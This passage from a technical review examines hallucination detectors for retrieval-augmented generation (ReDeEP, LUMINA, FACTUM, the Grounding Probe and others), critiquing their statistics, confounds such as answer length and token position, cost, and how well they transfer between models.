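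These roles may not be stable either. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) compared conflicts where one fact had been substituted and conflicts where a coherent text supported the false claim. Half of the top "context heads" in the first setting acted as "memory heads" in the second. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) concludes from this work that intervening on a single head may not reliably steer a model towards its context or its memory. The same problem could affect ReDeEP, which chooses a few heads in advance and interprets their scores in the same way for every answer.

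### LUMINA's four tests

*LUMINA* objects that Sun and colleagues linked their scores to errors but never showed that the scores reflect use of the context or of stored knowledge. A score could predict errors for some other reason. *LUMINA* therefore derives four predictions that should hold if its own two scores measure what they are meant to, and tests them on RAGTruth with four models. All four predictions held for every model (p < 0.001).

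The table gives the range of t-values across the models. The last column roughly converts them into standard deviations, assuming 65,000 tokens per test, split equally where the test compares two separate groups. *LUMINA* gives the number of tokens only as more than 65,000.

| Prediction | t-value | Approximate difference |
|---|---|---|
| The context score is higher with documents than without | 73–94 | 0.58–0.74 |
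| The context score is higher for summaries than for question answering | 6–28 | 0.05–0.22 |
| The internal knowledge score is higher without documents than with them | 91–109 | 0.36–0.43 |
| The internal knowledge score is higher for Yelp descriptions than for summaries | 8–16 | 0.06–0.12 |

*LUMINA* interprets the size of a t-value as a sign of how easily one can distinguish the two groups. But a t-value also depends on the number of tokens:

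t = difference in means ÷ (standard deviation × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

With 100 times as many tokens, the same difference gives a t-value ten times as high. A tiny difference of 0.05 standard deviations is therefore highly significant in this test. If the scores are normally distributed, a difference of that size means that a random summary token outscores a random question-answering token only about 51% of the time. For the largest difference in the table, 0.74, the figure is about 70%.

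The tokens are also not independent, because tokens from the same answer share a question and a passage. Suppose each answer has 130 tokens, and the scores of two tokens from the same answer have a correlation of 0.1. The t-values would then need to be divided by √(1 + 129 × 0.1), or 3.7. A t-value of 6.2 would fall to 1.7, which is barely significant, but the t-values above 70 would remain significant.

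The two comparisons with and without documents are the most informative, since they change the documents directly and show moderate differences. However, the first result nearly follows from the definition of the context score, which is the distance between the model's predictions with its documents and with random ones. Removing the relevant documents should reduce that distance. The internal knowledge score rises when the middle layers are more uncertain, and a model without its documents is probably less certain, so the second comparison can't separate recall from uncertainty.

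The other two comparisons assume that summaries depend more on the context than the other tasks do. That is plausible, but the tasks also differ in format and length. The tests can only rule out scores that fail them, since a measure of something else could also pass. *LUMINA* nevertheless concludes that a score that passes all the tests reflects the use of context or knowledge.

Random documents can change the model's behaviour as well as remove information. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that answered 83.7% of questions correctly without any context. When given three true but irrelevant passages and told to answer only from the context, the model declined to answer in all 147 runs. So a large distance between predictions with real and random documents may partly reflect a shift towards refusing. This probably affects LUMINA's scores most at the start of an answer, when no earlier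 words have committed the model to answering.

### FACTUM: false citations in long reports

*FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) challenges the idea that strong recall is a sign of error. It studies citations in long reports, such as "The standard dose for adults is 100 mg daily [Source: 1]". A citation is false if the cited document does not support the statement, even if another supplied document does.

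Two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, wrote reports based on 15 documents each. The reports averaged about 780 tokens for the smaller model and 1,090 for the larger. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model labelled 208 of the smaller model's citations correct and 93 false, and 465 of the larger model's correct and 107 false. Two people also checked 100 of the citations. The labelling model's average kappa with them was 0.68, close to the 0.71 between the two people.

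The detector, FACTUM, calculates four scores at the citation number, such as the "1" in "[Source: 1]". The last two columns show how correct citations compared with false ones.

| Score | What it measures | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context alignment | Similarity between the number's final hidden state and the average state of the source tokens, weighted by attention | Higher | Inconsistent |
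| Sink attention | Share of a head's attention on the first token of the input | Higher | Higher |
| Parametric force | Length of the vector that an FFN adds to the hidden state | Higher | Higher |
| Pathway alignment | Cosine similarity between what the attention heads and the FFN add | Higher | Lower with the best classifier |

Suppose the attention heads in one layer add (3, 0) to the hidden state and the FFN adds (3, 4). Parametric force is the length of the FFN's vector, 5, and pathway alignment is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, 9/(3 × 5) = 0.6. If the FFN adds (−3, 4) instead, the force is still 5 but the alignment is −0.6, and the FFN cancels what the heads added.

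Dassen and colleagues designed these scores to correct faults they see in ReDeEP's. They argue that ReDeEP's parametric knowledge score depends on the logit lens, which can be unreliable, and that its external context score covers the whole prompt, including instructions and the attention sink. However, ReDeEP's published formula for the external context score uses only the retrieved context.

FACTUM reduces each score to one number per citation, such as its mean, its standard deviation or its trend across the layers, and gives the four numbers to a classifier. These are the AUROC results with logistic regression, along with length-normalised entropy, which needs no classifier:

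| Signals | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.637 | 0.671 |
| ReDeEP's two scores | 0.668 | 0.536 |
| Context alignment and parametric force | 0.676 | 0.677 |
| All four FACTUM scores | 0.715 | 0.737 |

FACTUM's headline gain of 37.5% over ReDeEP compares AUROCs of 0.737 and 0.536. With another classifier, ReDeEP reaches 0.613 on the larger model and FACTUM reaches 0.736, which reduces the gain to 20%. FACTUM's AUROC is 0.07 to 0.08 higher than that of plain entropy, but its standard error is about 0.03 because there are so few false citations. FACTUM's precision on the larger model is 33%, so about two of every three citations it flags as false are correct.

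Dassen and colleagues infer that larger models produce correct citations in a different way from smaller ones. In the 3B model, the FFNs reinforce the attention heads, while in the 8B model each contributes something distinct. Two models are too few to support a claim about size. The analysis also used all the heads and layers of the smaller model but only the most predictive quarter of those in the larger one, so the difference may come from that selection. A "higher" score in these tests may mean a higher standard deviation or a steeper trend across layers rather than a higher average.

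### Does FACTUM contradict ReDeEP?

FACTUM links strong FFN activity to correct citations, while ReDeEP links it to ungrounded answers. Both findings can be true because they concern different tasks. Training may have taught a model the standard dose of a drug, but not how the 15 documents in a new prompt are numbered, so FFN activity at the citation number can't be simple recall of the right number. Dassen and colleagues suggest that the FFNs check the claim against stored knowledge, but their experiment doesn't test this. Strong activity might just accompany a confident choice of number.

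ReDeEP's score measures how much an FFN changes the next-word prediction, whereas FACTUM's measures the length of the vector the FFN adds. A long vector that raises the probability of "1" from 95% to 99% scores high on FACTUM's measure and low on ReDeEP's. The reverse can happen when a short vector tips a close choice between two words.

Dassen and colleagues ran ReDeEP's scores on their citations, but they report only how well the scores detect errors, not whether the parametric knowledge score was higher for correct or false citations. Their results therefore don't prove a direct contradiction, but they do weaken the general claim that more FFN activity means more recall and more recall means more errors. ReDeEP's own data already gave some reason to doubt this claim, since its parametric knowledge scores were lower for answers the model also knew without documents.

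### Answer length as a confound

Longer answers are more likely to contain an error. If each sentence has a 10% chance of containing an ungrounded span, independently of the others, 27% of three-sentence answers and 65% of ten-sentence answers will contain one. Niu and colleagues found that the number of ungrounded spans per answer in RAGTruth generally rises with the length of the answer. For news summaries, the number also rises with the length of the source article, from 0.29 spans for the shortest third to 0.44 for the longest. Any score that varies with either length can therefore predict errors without measuring how much the model uses the source.

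*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows how strong this effect can be for questions without documents, using answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Averaged over three datasets, the length of a single answer had an AUROC of 0.671 for Llama and 0.693 for Mistral, compared with 0.747 and 0.694 for EigenScore, one of the baselines in ReDeEP's tests. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. Length may predict errors partly because the tests counted refusals as errors, and a refusal is usually longer than a one-word answer to a trivia question, so the figures may overstate the effect of length in RAG.

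Researchers can test whether a detector's scores merely reflect answer length by comparing answers of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) divided its test data into four equal groups by length, and its internal-state detector had an AUROC between 0.955 and 0.980 in every group. Length therefore can't explain most of that detector's success. The same check on RAGTruth would also need to separate the three tasks, because they differ in length and error rate.

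### Position as a confound

Errors are also spread unevenly within responses. Niu and colleagues found that in RAGTruth they are significantly more common towards the end of summaries and answers to questions. In Yelp descriptions, more errors come in the first half, where the models describe the attributes of the business.

The clearest test of this confound comes from models that describe images. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, examined detectors that flag objects mentioned in a caption but absent from the image. They added a baseline that uses only an object's position in the caption and rates later objects as more likely to be absent.

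Across six models, this baseline had an average AUROC of 0.797, or 0.805 after dividing position by caption length. The best of five detectors that use internal signals reached 0.813. On one model, LLaVA-1.5-13B, position divided by length beat all five.

Chen, Yang and colleagues also changed the captions to test whether the detectors use position, since a similar AUROC doesn't prove that they do. In one test, they deleted the sentences before an object, which moved it closer to the start, and recorded how its scores changed. In another, they replaced those sentences with generic text, which removed the content but kept the object's position almost the same. Comparing the two changes separates the effect of position from the effect of content. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, position explained about 93% of the drop in a score based on attention to the image, and 98% of the drop in a score based on attention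 to the model's own words.

They also replaced the image with a blank grey one but kept the caption and its labels. A detector that depends on the image should then do no better than chance. The performance of the two attention detectors hardly changed, whereas detectors based on token probabilities fell to chance or below. The researchers also asked the model to describe the smallest and least obvious objects first, which made errors appear earlier. The attention detectors then performed close to chance.

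*HaloProbe* (2026) also finds that attention to the image falls as a caption gets longer. At the same position, absent objects often receive as much attention as real ones, or more. An invented example shows how averages can hide this:

| Position | Real objects: number | Attention | Absent objects: number | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 90 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.51 |
| Late | 60 | 0.20 | 40 | 0.21 |
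| All | 150 | 0.38 | 50 | 0.27 |

At any given position in the output, the model attends slightly more to the image when it names an absent object than when it names a present one. Its average attention to the image is still much lower for absent objects, because most of them are named late in the output, where attention to the image is lower. A researcher who looked only at the averages would wrongly conclude that the model attends less to the image when it makes an error.

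### What carries over from images to text

The closest equivalent in text is AggTruth's Sum score, which also falls as an answer gets longer if a head spreads its attention evenly. Errors in summaries and answers to questions also tend to come late, so Sum could partly be detecting late words.

The effect may not be the same size outside image captioning. Models tend to describe obvious objects first and small ones later, which creates a particularly strong link between position and error in captions. RAGTruth's Yelp descriptions have a different pattern. The two attention detectors for images also use fixed sums, while Lookback Lens could learn either to exploit position or to correct for it.

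The tests are easy to adapt to text. A baseline could use only the type of task, the lengths of the passage and answer, and the position of each token. Researchers could then measure how much the internal signals add to it. To adapt the blank-image test, they could give ReDeEP or Lookback Lens an unrelated passage but keep the original answer and labels. If the detector still predicted the labels well, it would not be measuring whether the passage supports the answer.

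What a score measures may also depend on the token's position within an ungrounded span. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) separates the first token of a span from later ones when it tests signals such as entropy. In "free of charge", the model introduces the unsupported claim at "free", and "of charge" then follows almost automatically. A signal at "charge" may therefore reflect ordinary phrase completion, even though all three words have the same label.

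### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would control what the passage contains and what the model has learned. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on the invented fact that the Kestrel Bridge opened in 1998, and another copy on the same amount of unrelated text. Each copy would then process the answer "The bridge opened in May 1998" with one of two passages of equal length. This gives four cases:

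| | Passage gives 1998 | Passage gives no year |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on 1998 | Passage and memory | Memory only |
| Model not trained on 1998 | Passage only | Neither |

The answer, its length and the position of "1998" are the same in all four cases. A valid context score should be higher in the "passage only" case than in the "memory only" case, and a valid recall score should be lower. The "neither" case separates recall from uncertainty, because there is no stored fact to recall but the model's uncertainty should be high. If the recall score is highest there, it is mainly measuring uncertainty. Researchers would need to repeat this comparison with many facts and report the size of the difference per answer, not just t-values over tokens.

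Even a valid score might not identify the cause of errors. Testing for the cause requires intervening on ungrounded answers. Researchers could find cases where the model writes the wrong year although the passage gives the right one, then strengthen the copying heads or weaken the late FFNs while the model regenerates the answer. As a control, they would make changes of the same size to other components. They would measure the share of answers that become grounded, according to human labels, rather than the loss. If changing the copying heads or late FFNs corrected no more errors than the control changes did, the scores could still measure copying and recall accurately, but an imbalance between the two would not explain those errors.

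## Do detectors need a model's internals, or is the text enough?

The practical question is whether internal signals find ungrounded text better than a checker that reads only the source and the answer. A text-only checker is itself a neural network with hidden states, so a detector can use the internals of either the generator or an observer model that has only read the finished text. Most early comparisons tested the generator's internals against fairly weak text-only checkers.

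### Early comparisons

Chuang and colleagues compared Lookback Lens with two entailment models: Vectara's, trained on about 731,000 examples, and a small one they trained on the same data as Lookback Lens. The table gives AUROC, and every detector except Vectara's was trained on one task and tested on the other.

| Detector | Given spans: summaries | Questions | Windows: summaries | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
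| Vectara's entailment model | 0.766 | 0.586 | 0.571 | 0.618 |
| Small entailment model | 0.551 | 0.710 | 0.530 | 0.649 |
| Hidden states, layer 28 | 0.836 | 0.847 | 0.577 | 0.588 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.853 | 0.820 | 0.661 | 0.660 |

Lookback Lens beat Vectara's model in every comparison, by 0.04 to 0.23, while training on less than a hundredth as much data. But the test probably favours internal signals. A given span may be only a phrase, such as "free of charge", and a window of eight tokens often starts or ends mid-sentence. Entailment models such as Vectara's are trained on complete statements and may not recognise what a fragment refers to, whereas attention weights depend on the whole answer so far.

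ReDeEP's advantage over text-only methods was smaller. On Llama-2-7B's RAGTruth answers, its AUROC was 0.746, compared with 0.729 for RAGAS and 0.674 for ChainPoll, which asks a language model for several reasoned verdicts and averages them. The results of text-only methods also depend heavily on their setup. For P(True), which uses the probability a model gives to an answer being true, the ReDeEP paper reports 0.709 on these answers and *LUMINA* reports 0.520. For RefChecker, they report 0.691 and 0.587.

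### A comparison with stronger judges

*InterpDetect* includes more capable judges. Its detector computes ReDeEP's two scores with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and gives them to a classifier. The test uses questions about company financial reports, with answers from Qwen3-0.6B itself and from GPT-4.1 mini. These are the F1 scores for whole answers:

| Detector | Answers by Qwen3-0.6B | Answers by GPT-4.1 mini |
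|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted | 84.4% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 80.9% | 55.9% |
| RAGAS, using GPT-4.1 | 77.7% | 76.2% |
| InterpDetect | 74.7% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, prompted | 31.5% | 44.8% |

GPT-5 had the highest F1 on both sets of answers, though its lead was narrow on GPT-4.1 mini's. On that set, it caught 66% of the ungrounded answers with 92% precision, while InterpDetect caught 94% with 63% precision. A developer who wants to miss as few ungrounded answers as possible might still prefer InterpDetect.

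The labels may give InterpDetect an advantage over GPT-5. They came from LettuceDetect, the text-only span tagger, and the researchers kept an answer only if at least one of two model judges agreed with the tagger. Unlike GPT-5, InterpDetect's classifier was trained on these labels, and the test labels appear to come from the same procedure. Part of InterpDetect's score may therefore reflect how well it imitates LettuceDetect.

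The internal signals of Qwen3-0.6B were much more useful than its own verdicts. A later study tested this difference with larger models and human labels.

### The Grounding Probe

The Grounding Probe of Rathmayr and colleagues uses an observer model's hidden states and works in five steps:

1. Join the passages, the question and the answer into one text, and run it through the observer once. The observer generates nothing.
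2. Take the hidden states of the answer's tokens at a middle layer and average them. If each word of the bridge answer is one token, 15 vectors become one.
3. Rescale each number in the average, using its mean and standard deviation in the training data.
4. Reduce the result to 512 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the training vectors vary most.
5. Use logistic regression to turn these numbers into a probability that the answer is ungrounded.

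The probe leaves out the hidden states of the passages and question. These are identical for every answer to the same prompt, so they can't distinguish a grounded answer from an ungrounded one.

Rathmayr and colleagues chose the layer and the averaging method by cross-validation on 5,000 training answers. Averaging at the best layer for each observer gave an AUROC of 0.733 to 0.803, compared with 0.668 to 0.736 for averaging at the final layer and 0.632 to 0.703 for using only the second-last token. Averaging beat the single token at every layer they tried, even though it might be expected to hide short errors such as "free of charge".

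They then trained the probe on RAGTruth's 15,090 training answers, using four observers: Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B. Training took 14 to 50 minutes per observer on one A100 graphics card.

The type of label mattered too. Rathmayr and colleagues also trained probes on at least 100,000 answers to questions asked without documents, with each answer labelled by whether it matched a reference answer. On RAGTruth, these probes scored 0.642 to 0.723, while probes trained on groundedness labels scored 0.879 to 0.894. The two sets of probes differed in other ways, such as numerical precision, but the gap was still at least 0.08 when both used the full hidden states.

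### Preventing the probe from memorising

Without the fourth step, the probe overfit its training data. With Qwen2.5-14B, whose hidden states have 5,120 dimensions, its AUROC was 0.9995 on the training answers but 0.801 on the test answers. Keeping 512 components raised the test AUROC to 0.894. Across the four observers, the gap between training and test AUROC fell from 0.087–0.202 to 0.009–0.013.

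A stronger penalty on large weights had nearly the same effect. With a penalty chosen on the training data, probes that used the full hidden states scored 0.886 to 0.900 on the test answers, slightly better than the probes with 512 components. Rathmayr and colleagues kept the 512 components because this avoids a search for the right penalty.

### Results on the same 2,700 answers

The next table compares detectors on the 2,700 answers in RAGTruth's test set, of which 34.9% are ungrounded. F1 uses a fixed cut-off of 0.5.

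| Detector | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters | 0.663 | 0.577 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 0.661 | 0.239 |
| LettuceDetect, base | 0.840 | 0.751 |
| LettuceDetect, large | 0.864 | 0.792 |
| Grounding Probe, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.879 | 0.738 |
| Grounding Probe, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.884 | 0.752 |
| Grounding Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.888 | 0.755 |
| Grounding Probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.894 | 0.763 |
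| LettuceDetect, large, with Qwen2.5-14B probe | 0.924 | 0.820 |

The best probe scores 0.030 higher than LettuceDetect at ranking answers, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.015 to 0.045. But LettuceDetect has the higher F1 at the default cut-off, 0.792 against 0.763, so a developer who kept the standard settings would get better decisions from LettuceDetect.

Almost all of the probe's advantage in ranking comes from news summaries, where it scores 0.838 and LettuceDetect scores 0.746. The two are nearly equal on question answering (0.858 and 0.855), and LettuceDetect is ahead on Yelp descriptions (0.897 against 0.880). Yelp descriptions restate structured data, so unsupported details are often easy to spot by comparing words. Summaries rephrase their sources much more, which may be why LettuceDetect has more difficulty with them.

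The combined detector in the last row averages the probe's score with LettuceDetect's highest token score, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. Rathmayr and colleagues chose these weights on the test answers, but equal weights also give an AUROC of 0.924, though F1 falls from 0.820 to 0.804. Combining the two detectors clearly improves ranking, but this doesn't prove that the hidden states supplied information the tagger couldn't get from the text. Averaging two text-only taggers that make different mistakes might also help, and the study doesn't report testing this.

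Answer length explains little of the best probe's success. Length alone has an AUROC of 0.664 on these answers, but when Rathmayr and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, the probe's AUROC fell just slightly, from 0.894 to 0.881.

### Why the prompted models did so badly

To test the observers as judges, Rathmayr and colleagues asked each one whether any part of the answer was unsupported, and used the probability of "yes" as its score. The AUROC ranged from 0.418 for Llama-3.1-8B, which is worse than guessing, to 0.728 for Qwen2.5-14B. The probes on the same models scored at least 0.166 higher. Both methods use a single pass over the same text, so the hidden states contain information that the probability of "yes" doesn't capture.

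This comparison is weaker evidence about text-only checking in general. The researchers wrote one prompt and did not adjust it for any model, so they treat the judges' results as lower bounds. The probe had also learned RAGTruth's labelling conventions in training, while the judges had seen no examples. A fairer test would give the probe and the judges the same labelled examples.

Text-only detectors trained on these labels, such as RAG-HAT and the Qwen3.5-2B tagger, have about the same F1 as the combined detector. GPT-4 Turbo, which was not trained on them, about matches the best probe when given the better of its two prompts. The Grounding Probe study did not test any current frontier model as a judge, so it can't show whether a probe beats the best judges available in 2026.

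MiniCheck's result is even weaker than it looks. Its AUROC within single tasks was only 0.490 to 0.605, and simply flagging every Yelp description and nothing else would give an AUROC of about 0.72 on these answers.

The result is reversed on LLM-AggreFact, whose sentence-length claims suit MiniCheck better than whole answers do. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* tested seven observer models there, and their balanced accuracy ranged from 67.1% to 69.9%, compared with 75.0% for MiniCheck. These detectors used HHEM's entailment score as well as internal signals. The paper attributes the lower accuracy to its training data, in which sources were cut to 1,200 characters, while sources in LLM-AggreFact average about 3,000. Together, the two studies suggest that a match between training and test data can matter more than whether a detector uses hidden states.

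### How pooling generators raises the scores

RAGTruth's test set contains 450 answers from each of six generators, whose error rates differ greatly. The next table gives the AUROC for each generator. The probe uses Qwen2.5-14B.

| Generator | Ungrounded answers | LettuceDetect, large | Probe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 0.767 | 0.811 | 0.872 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.2% | 0.731 | 0.824 | 0.858 |
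| Mistral-7B | 55.8% | 0.882 | 0.886 | 0.931 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2% | 0.820 | 0.842 | 0.875 |
| Llama-2-13B | 46.0% | 0.885 | 0.916 | 0.934 |
| Llama-2-70B | 38.0% | 0.873 | 0.865 | 0.904 |
| Average of the six | 34.9% | 0.826 | 0.857 | 0.896 |
| All answers pooled | 34.9% | 0.864 | 0.894 | 0.924 |

The combined detector's AUROC averages 0.896 when the six generators are scored separately, but is 0.924 when their answers are pooled. With pooled answers, a detector also scores higher if it can tell error-prone generators from reliable ones.

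This effect can be large. In the extreme case, a detector scores each answer only by the error rate of the model that wrote it. All answers from one model then get the same score, so the AUROC within any one model is 0.5, but the error rates in the table imply an AUROC of 0.72 on the pooled answers.

Pooling generators raises the scores of LettuceDetect and the probe by nearly the same amount, so it doesn't explain the probe's lead. But it makes both look better than they would in a system with a single generator. Pooling tasks also raises scores. The probe's average over the three tasks scored separately is 0.859, compared with 0.894 for all answers together.

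F1 also depends on how often the generator makes errors. Suppose a detector catches 80% of ungrounded answers and wrongly flags 20% of grounded ones. If 35% of the answers are ungrounded, its F1 is 0.74. If only 10% are, most of its flags are false alarms and its F1 falls to 0.44, although it is no worse at telling grounded from ungrounded answers. The Grounding Probe's F1 of about 0.40 on answers by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo fits this pattern. Combining it with LettuceDetect raises F1 on those answers to between 0.56 and 0.58, still low. Since newer generators may also make few errors, a developer would need to choose a new cut-off for each system.

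### New generators and other datasets

The probe's training data included answers from all six generators, so the table doesn't show how well the probe would do on a new generator. Rathmayr and colleagues ran three controls to find out.

In one control, the probe was trained without one generator's answers, on the same amount of data, and then tested on those answers. The average AUROC was 0.002 to 0.004 higher than when training included the generator. However, the probe had still seen the test prompts, because RAGTruth contains answers to each prompt from all six models. When another control removed these prompts as well, leaving out the generator lowered the AUROC by 0.003 on average, with changes from −0.018 to +0.013 for individual generators. In the last control, replacing some training answers with others to keep the amount of data equal changed the AUROC by only 0.001.

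These results suggest that a new generator would reduce the probe's AUROC by no more than about 0.02. But all six generators date from 2023, and four are closely related or similar open models. Answers from a 2026 model could differ much more.

The probes transferred less well to HaluEval, whose errors ChatGPT wrote on request. Without training on HaluEval, the four probes scored 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering, 0.682 to 0.804 on dialogue and 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries. RAGTruth has no dialogue, which may explain the weaker dialogue scores, but it does have summaries, and the probes still scored 0.10 to 0.17 lower on HaluEval's summaries than on RAGTruth's. The high question-answering scores are some evidence that the probes learned more than RAGTruth's labelling conventions.

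### Does the signal come from the writer or the reader?

The Grounding Probe has no access to the generator's computation. If it works as well as a probe with that access, the useful signal must lie in how a capable model represents the answer when reading it alongside the source. LettuceDetect fits this view, since it also classifies tokens from the internal representations of a model that reads the text. The main difference is that LettuceDetect's training adjusts the whole model, while the Grounding Probe leaves the observer model unchanged.

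The best available comparison combines results from several papers. All the detectors below were tested on RAGTruth answers from the same generators, and the values are AUROC.

| Detector | Model it reads | Labels for training | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | Generator | Few, for settings | 0.746 | 0.824 | 0.762 |
| LUMINA | Generator | None | 0.765 | 0.857 | 0.769 |
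| SAPLMA | Generator | Yes | 0.651 | 0.834 | 0.807 |
| RAGLens | Generator | Yes | 0.841 | 0.896 | – |
| LettuceDetect, large | Its own | Yes | 0.820 | 0.885 | 0.882 |
| Grounding Probe | Qwen2.5-14B | Yes | 0.842 | 0.916 | 0.886 |

The Grounding Probe scores 0.916 on answers by Llama-2-13B. *LUMINA* reports a score of 0.857 for the same model processing its own answers, though the probe has the advantage of labelled training data. Rathmayr and colleagues don't claim to improve on LUMINA, because they mistakenly believe its score is for answers by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

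RAGLens is the closest match to the Grounding Probe, since both learn from labels and use the whole answer. On Llama-2-7B's answers, RAGLens scores 0.841 with the generator's internals, and the Grounding Probe scores 0.842 without them. Access to the generator therefore brought no visible benefit, but the two detectors use different classifiers, and the Grounding Probe uses Qwen2.5-14B, which is newer and larger than Llama-2-7B. A more capable model could be making up for the loss of some information that only the generator has.

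A direct test would train two probes with the same method, labels and answers, one on the generator's hidden states and one on an observer's. Rathmayr and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't run it. They couldn't for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, whose internals are closed, but the other four generators are open. Running Llama-2-7B over its own answers would take a single pass per answer. Ideally, the observer would be about as capable as the generator, so that a difference in capability would not affect the result.

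In 2023, CH-Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between probes on Llama-2-13B, which wrote the answers, and probes on Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B. However, models from one family have similar training and may represent text in similar ways. *LUMINA* also used different models to read the answers. Llama-2-7B did as well as or better than Llama-3-8B on answers that Llama-3-8B wrote, but LUMINA's scores don't come from trained probes.

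Two other studies compared probes across model families, but they looked at factual errors in answers written without supplied documents. Obeso and colleagues trained probes on five models and found that a probe's AUROC on another model's answers was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on its own model's answers.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used a more careful design. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using hidden states from the question alone. Some probes used hidden states from the model that would answer, and others used hidden states from a different model of similar size. On ordinary test sets, probes using the answering model's own states were not consistently more accurate.

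Ashuach and colleagues suspected that this was because models tend to find the same questions hard. On factual questions, any two of their models were both right or both wrong about 80% of the time, so a probe that detects whether one model knows the answer will usually be right about the other. They therefore also tested the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. The model's own states now gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but still none on mathematics problems.

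A model's hidden states can therefore contain some information about its own knowledge that other models lack, but it is less clear that this helps to detect ungrounded text. Whether a passage supports an answer depends only on the two texts, which any observer can read, while whether a model recalls a fact depends on the model. The generator's states could still help if the observer reads less well than the generator. Obeso and colleagues found that all their probes did worse on answers from larger models, and the Grounding Probe had its lowest AUROC on GPT-4's answers. Repeating the method of Ashuach and colleagues with supplied documents and groundedness labels would show whether the generator's states add anything.

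### Access, cost and speed

Text-only checkers and observer probes work with any generator, including closed ones. Some detectors need more than the text but less than full access to the model's internals. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) describes a detector that uses only the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each step, which many commercial services provide. The detector got good results with ten or fewer probabilities per step, and the paper also reports trying it in a RAG system for finance.

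The next table lists the times that researchers have measured for one answer. The graphics cards differ, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Detector | What it needs | Time per answer | Graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect, large | Text | 0.08 s | A100 |
| Grounding Probe | Text and an open observer | 0.06–0.20 s | A100 |
| LUMINA | Hidden states and token probabilities | 0.54–0.88 s | H100 |
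| ReDeEP | Hidden states and attention weights | 0.72–1.17 s | H100 |
| InterpDetect | Hidden states and attention weights | 42 s | L4 |

A detector that uses a small model isn't necessarily fast. InterpDetect's model has 0.6 billion parameters and needs about 2 GB of graphics memory, but the method computes scores for every head and FFN, and each FFN score requires two predictions over the whole vocabulary. The Grounding Probe needs only one pass through the observer, after which the classifier takes less than half a millisecond. Methods that sample several answers and compare them take five to ten times as much computation as generating one answer.

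An observer also needs its own memory. At two bytes per parameter, Qwen2.5-14B's weights take up 28 GB, compared with about 0.8 GB for LettuceDetect. Combining LettuceDetect with a probe on the smallest observer, Qwen2.5-3B, works nearly as well, with an AUROC of 0.915 compared with 0.924 for the 14B version. If the two detectors run at the same time on separate cards, the smaller combination should take about 0.08 seconds and the larger one 0.20, though a test of parallel running took a third longer than such estimates.

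A trained probe also depends on the exact set-up of the observer. Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally ran some observers at a different numerical precision from the one used in training, and AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16. Changing the observer requires extracting new hidden states and training a new probe, which takes under an hour per model once the right layer is known.

When the generator's internals are available, reading them takes the least computation. The model has already computed its hidden states, so a linear probe adds almost no work and needs no second model. The probe can also score each token as the model writes, as the detectors of Obeso and colleagues and of Ridder and colleagues do, while the Grounding Probe, as tested, needs the complete answer. If a company runs its own open model and wants to stop an unsupported claim before the user sees it, this speed may be a better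 reason to use the generator's internals than any gain in accuracy.

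## Does a detector carry over to another model?

A detector that uses the generator's own internals takes little compute to run, but a company that replaces its generator may have to label new answers and retrain the detector. It could try to avoid this by applying the old detector to the new model's internals, which works only if the two models' internals correspond in some way. Alternatively, it could use a detector based on the internals of a separate observer model and run that model on the new generator's answers.

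### Why the internals of two models don't line up

The numbering of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so if heads 3 and 20 were swapped along with their weights, the model would write the same text. Two models may both have a head that copies dates from the passage, but at different head positions. Lookback Lens learns one coefficient per head position, so a detector trained on the first model would apply the date-copying head's coefficient to an unrelated head in the second.

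*LEMON* measured this mismatch between Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. When describing the same restaurant from RAGTruth's Yelp data, both models wrote that it opens from Monday to Sunday, although the record shows it closed on Mondays. At the word "Sunday", the lookback ratios of heads at matching positions had a correlation of only 0.04. Head 13 in layer 30 had a ratio close to the maximum in Llama and close to zero in Mistral. Across 104 ungrounded words that the two models shared, the average correlation was 0.07 and the highest was 0.19.

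Models also differ in depth. Llama-2-13B has 40 layers and Qwen2.5-7B has 28. Matching layers by relative depth doesn't always solve this, even within one family. For summaries, *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* finds that attention to the source best separates grounded from ungrounded text in layer 18 of 28 in a Llama-3 model with 3 billion parameters, but in the fifth of 32 layers in the version with 8 billion.

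Hidden states differ in size between models, and the number at a given position doesn't have the same meaning in each model. Suppose one model represents "unsupported" as (1, 0) and another represents it as (0, 1). A probe with weights of 2 and 0 gives 2 for the first model and 0 for the second, although both states carry the same information.

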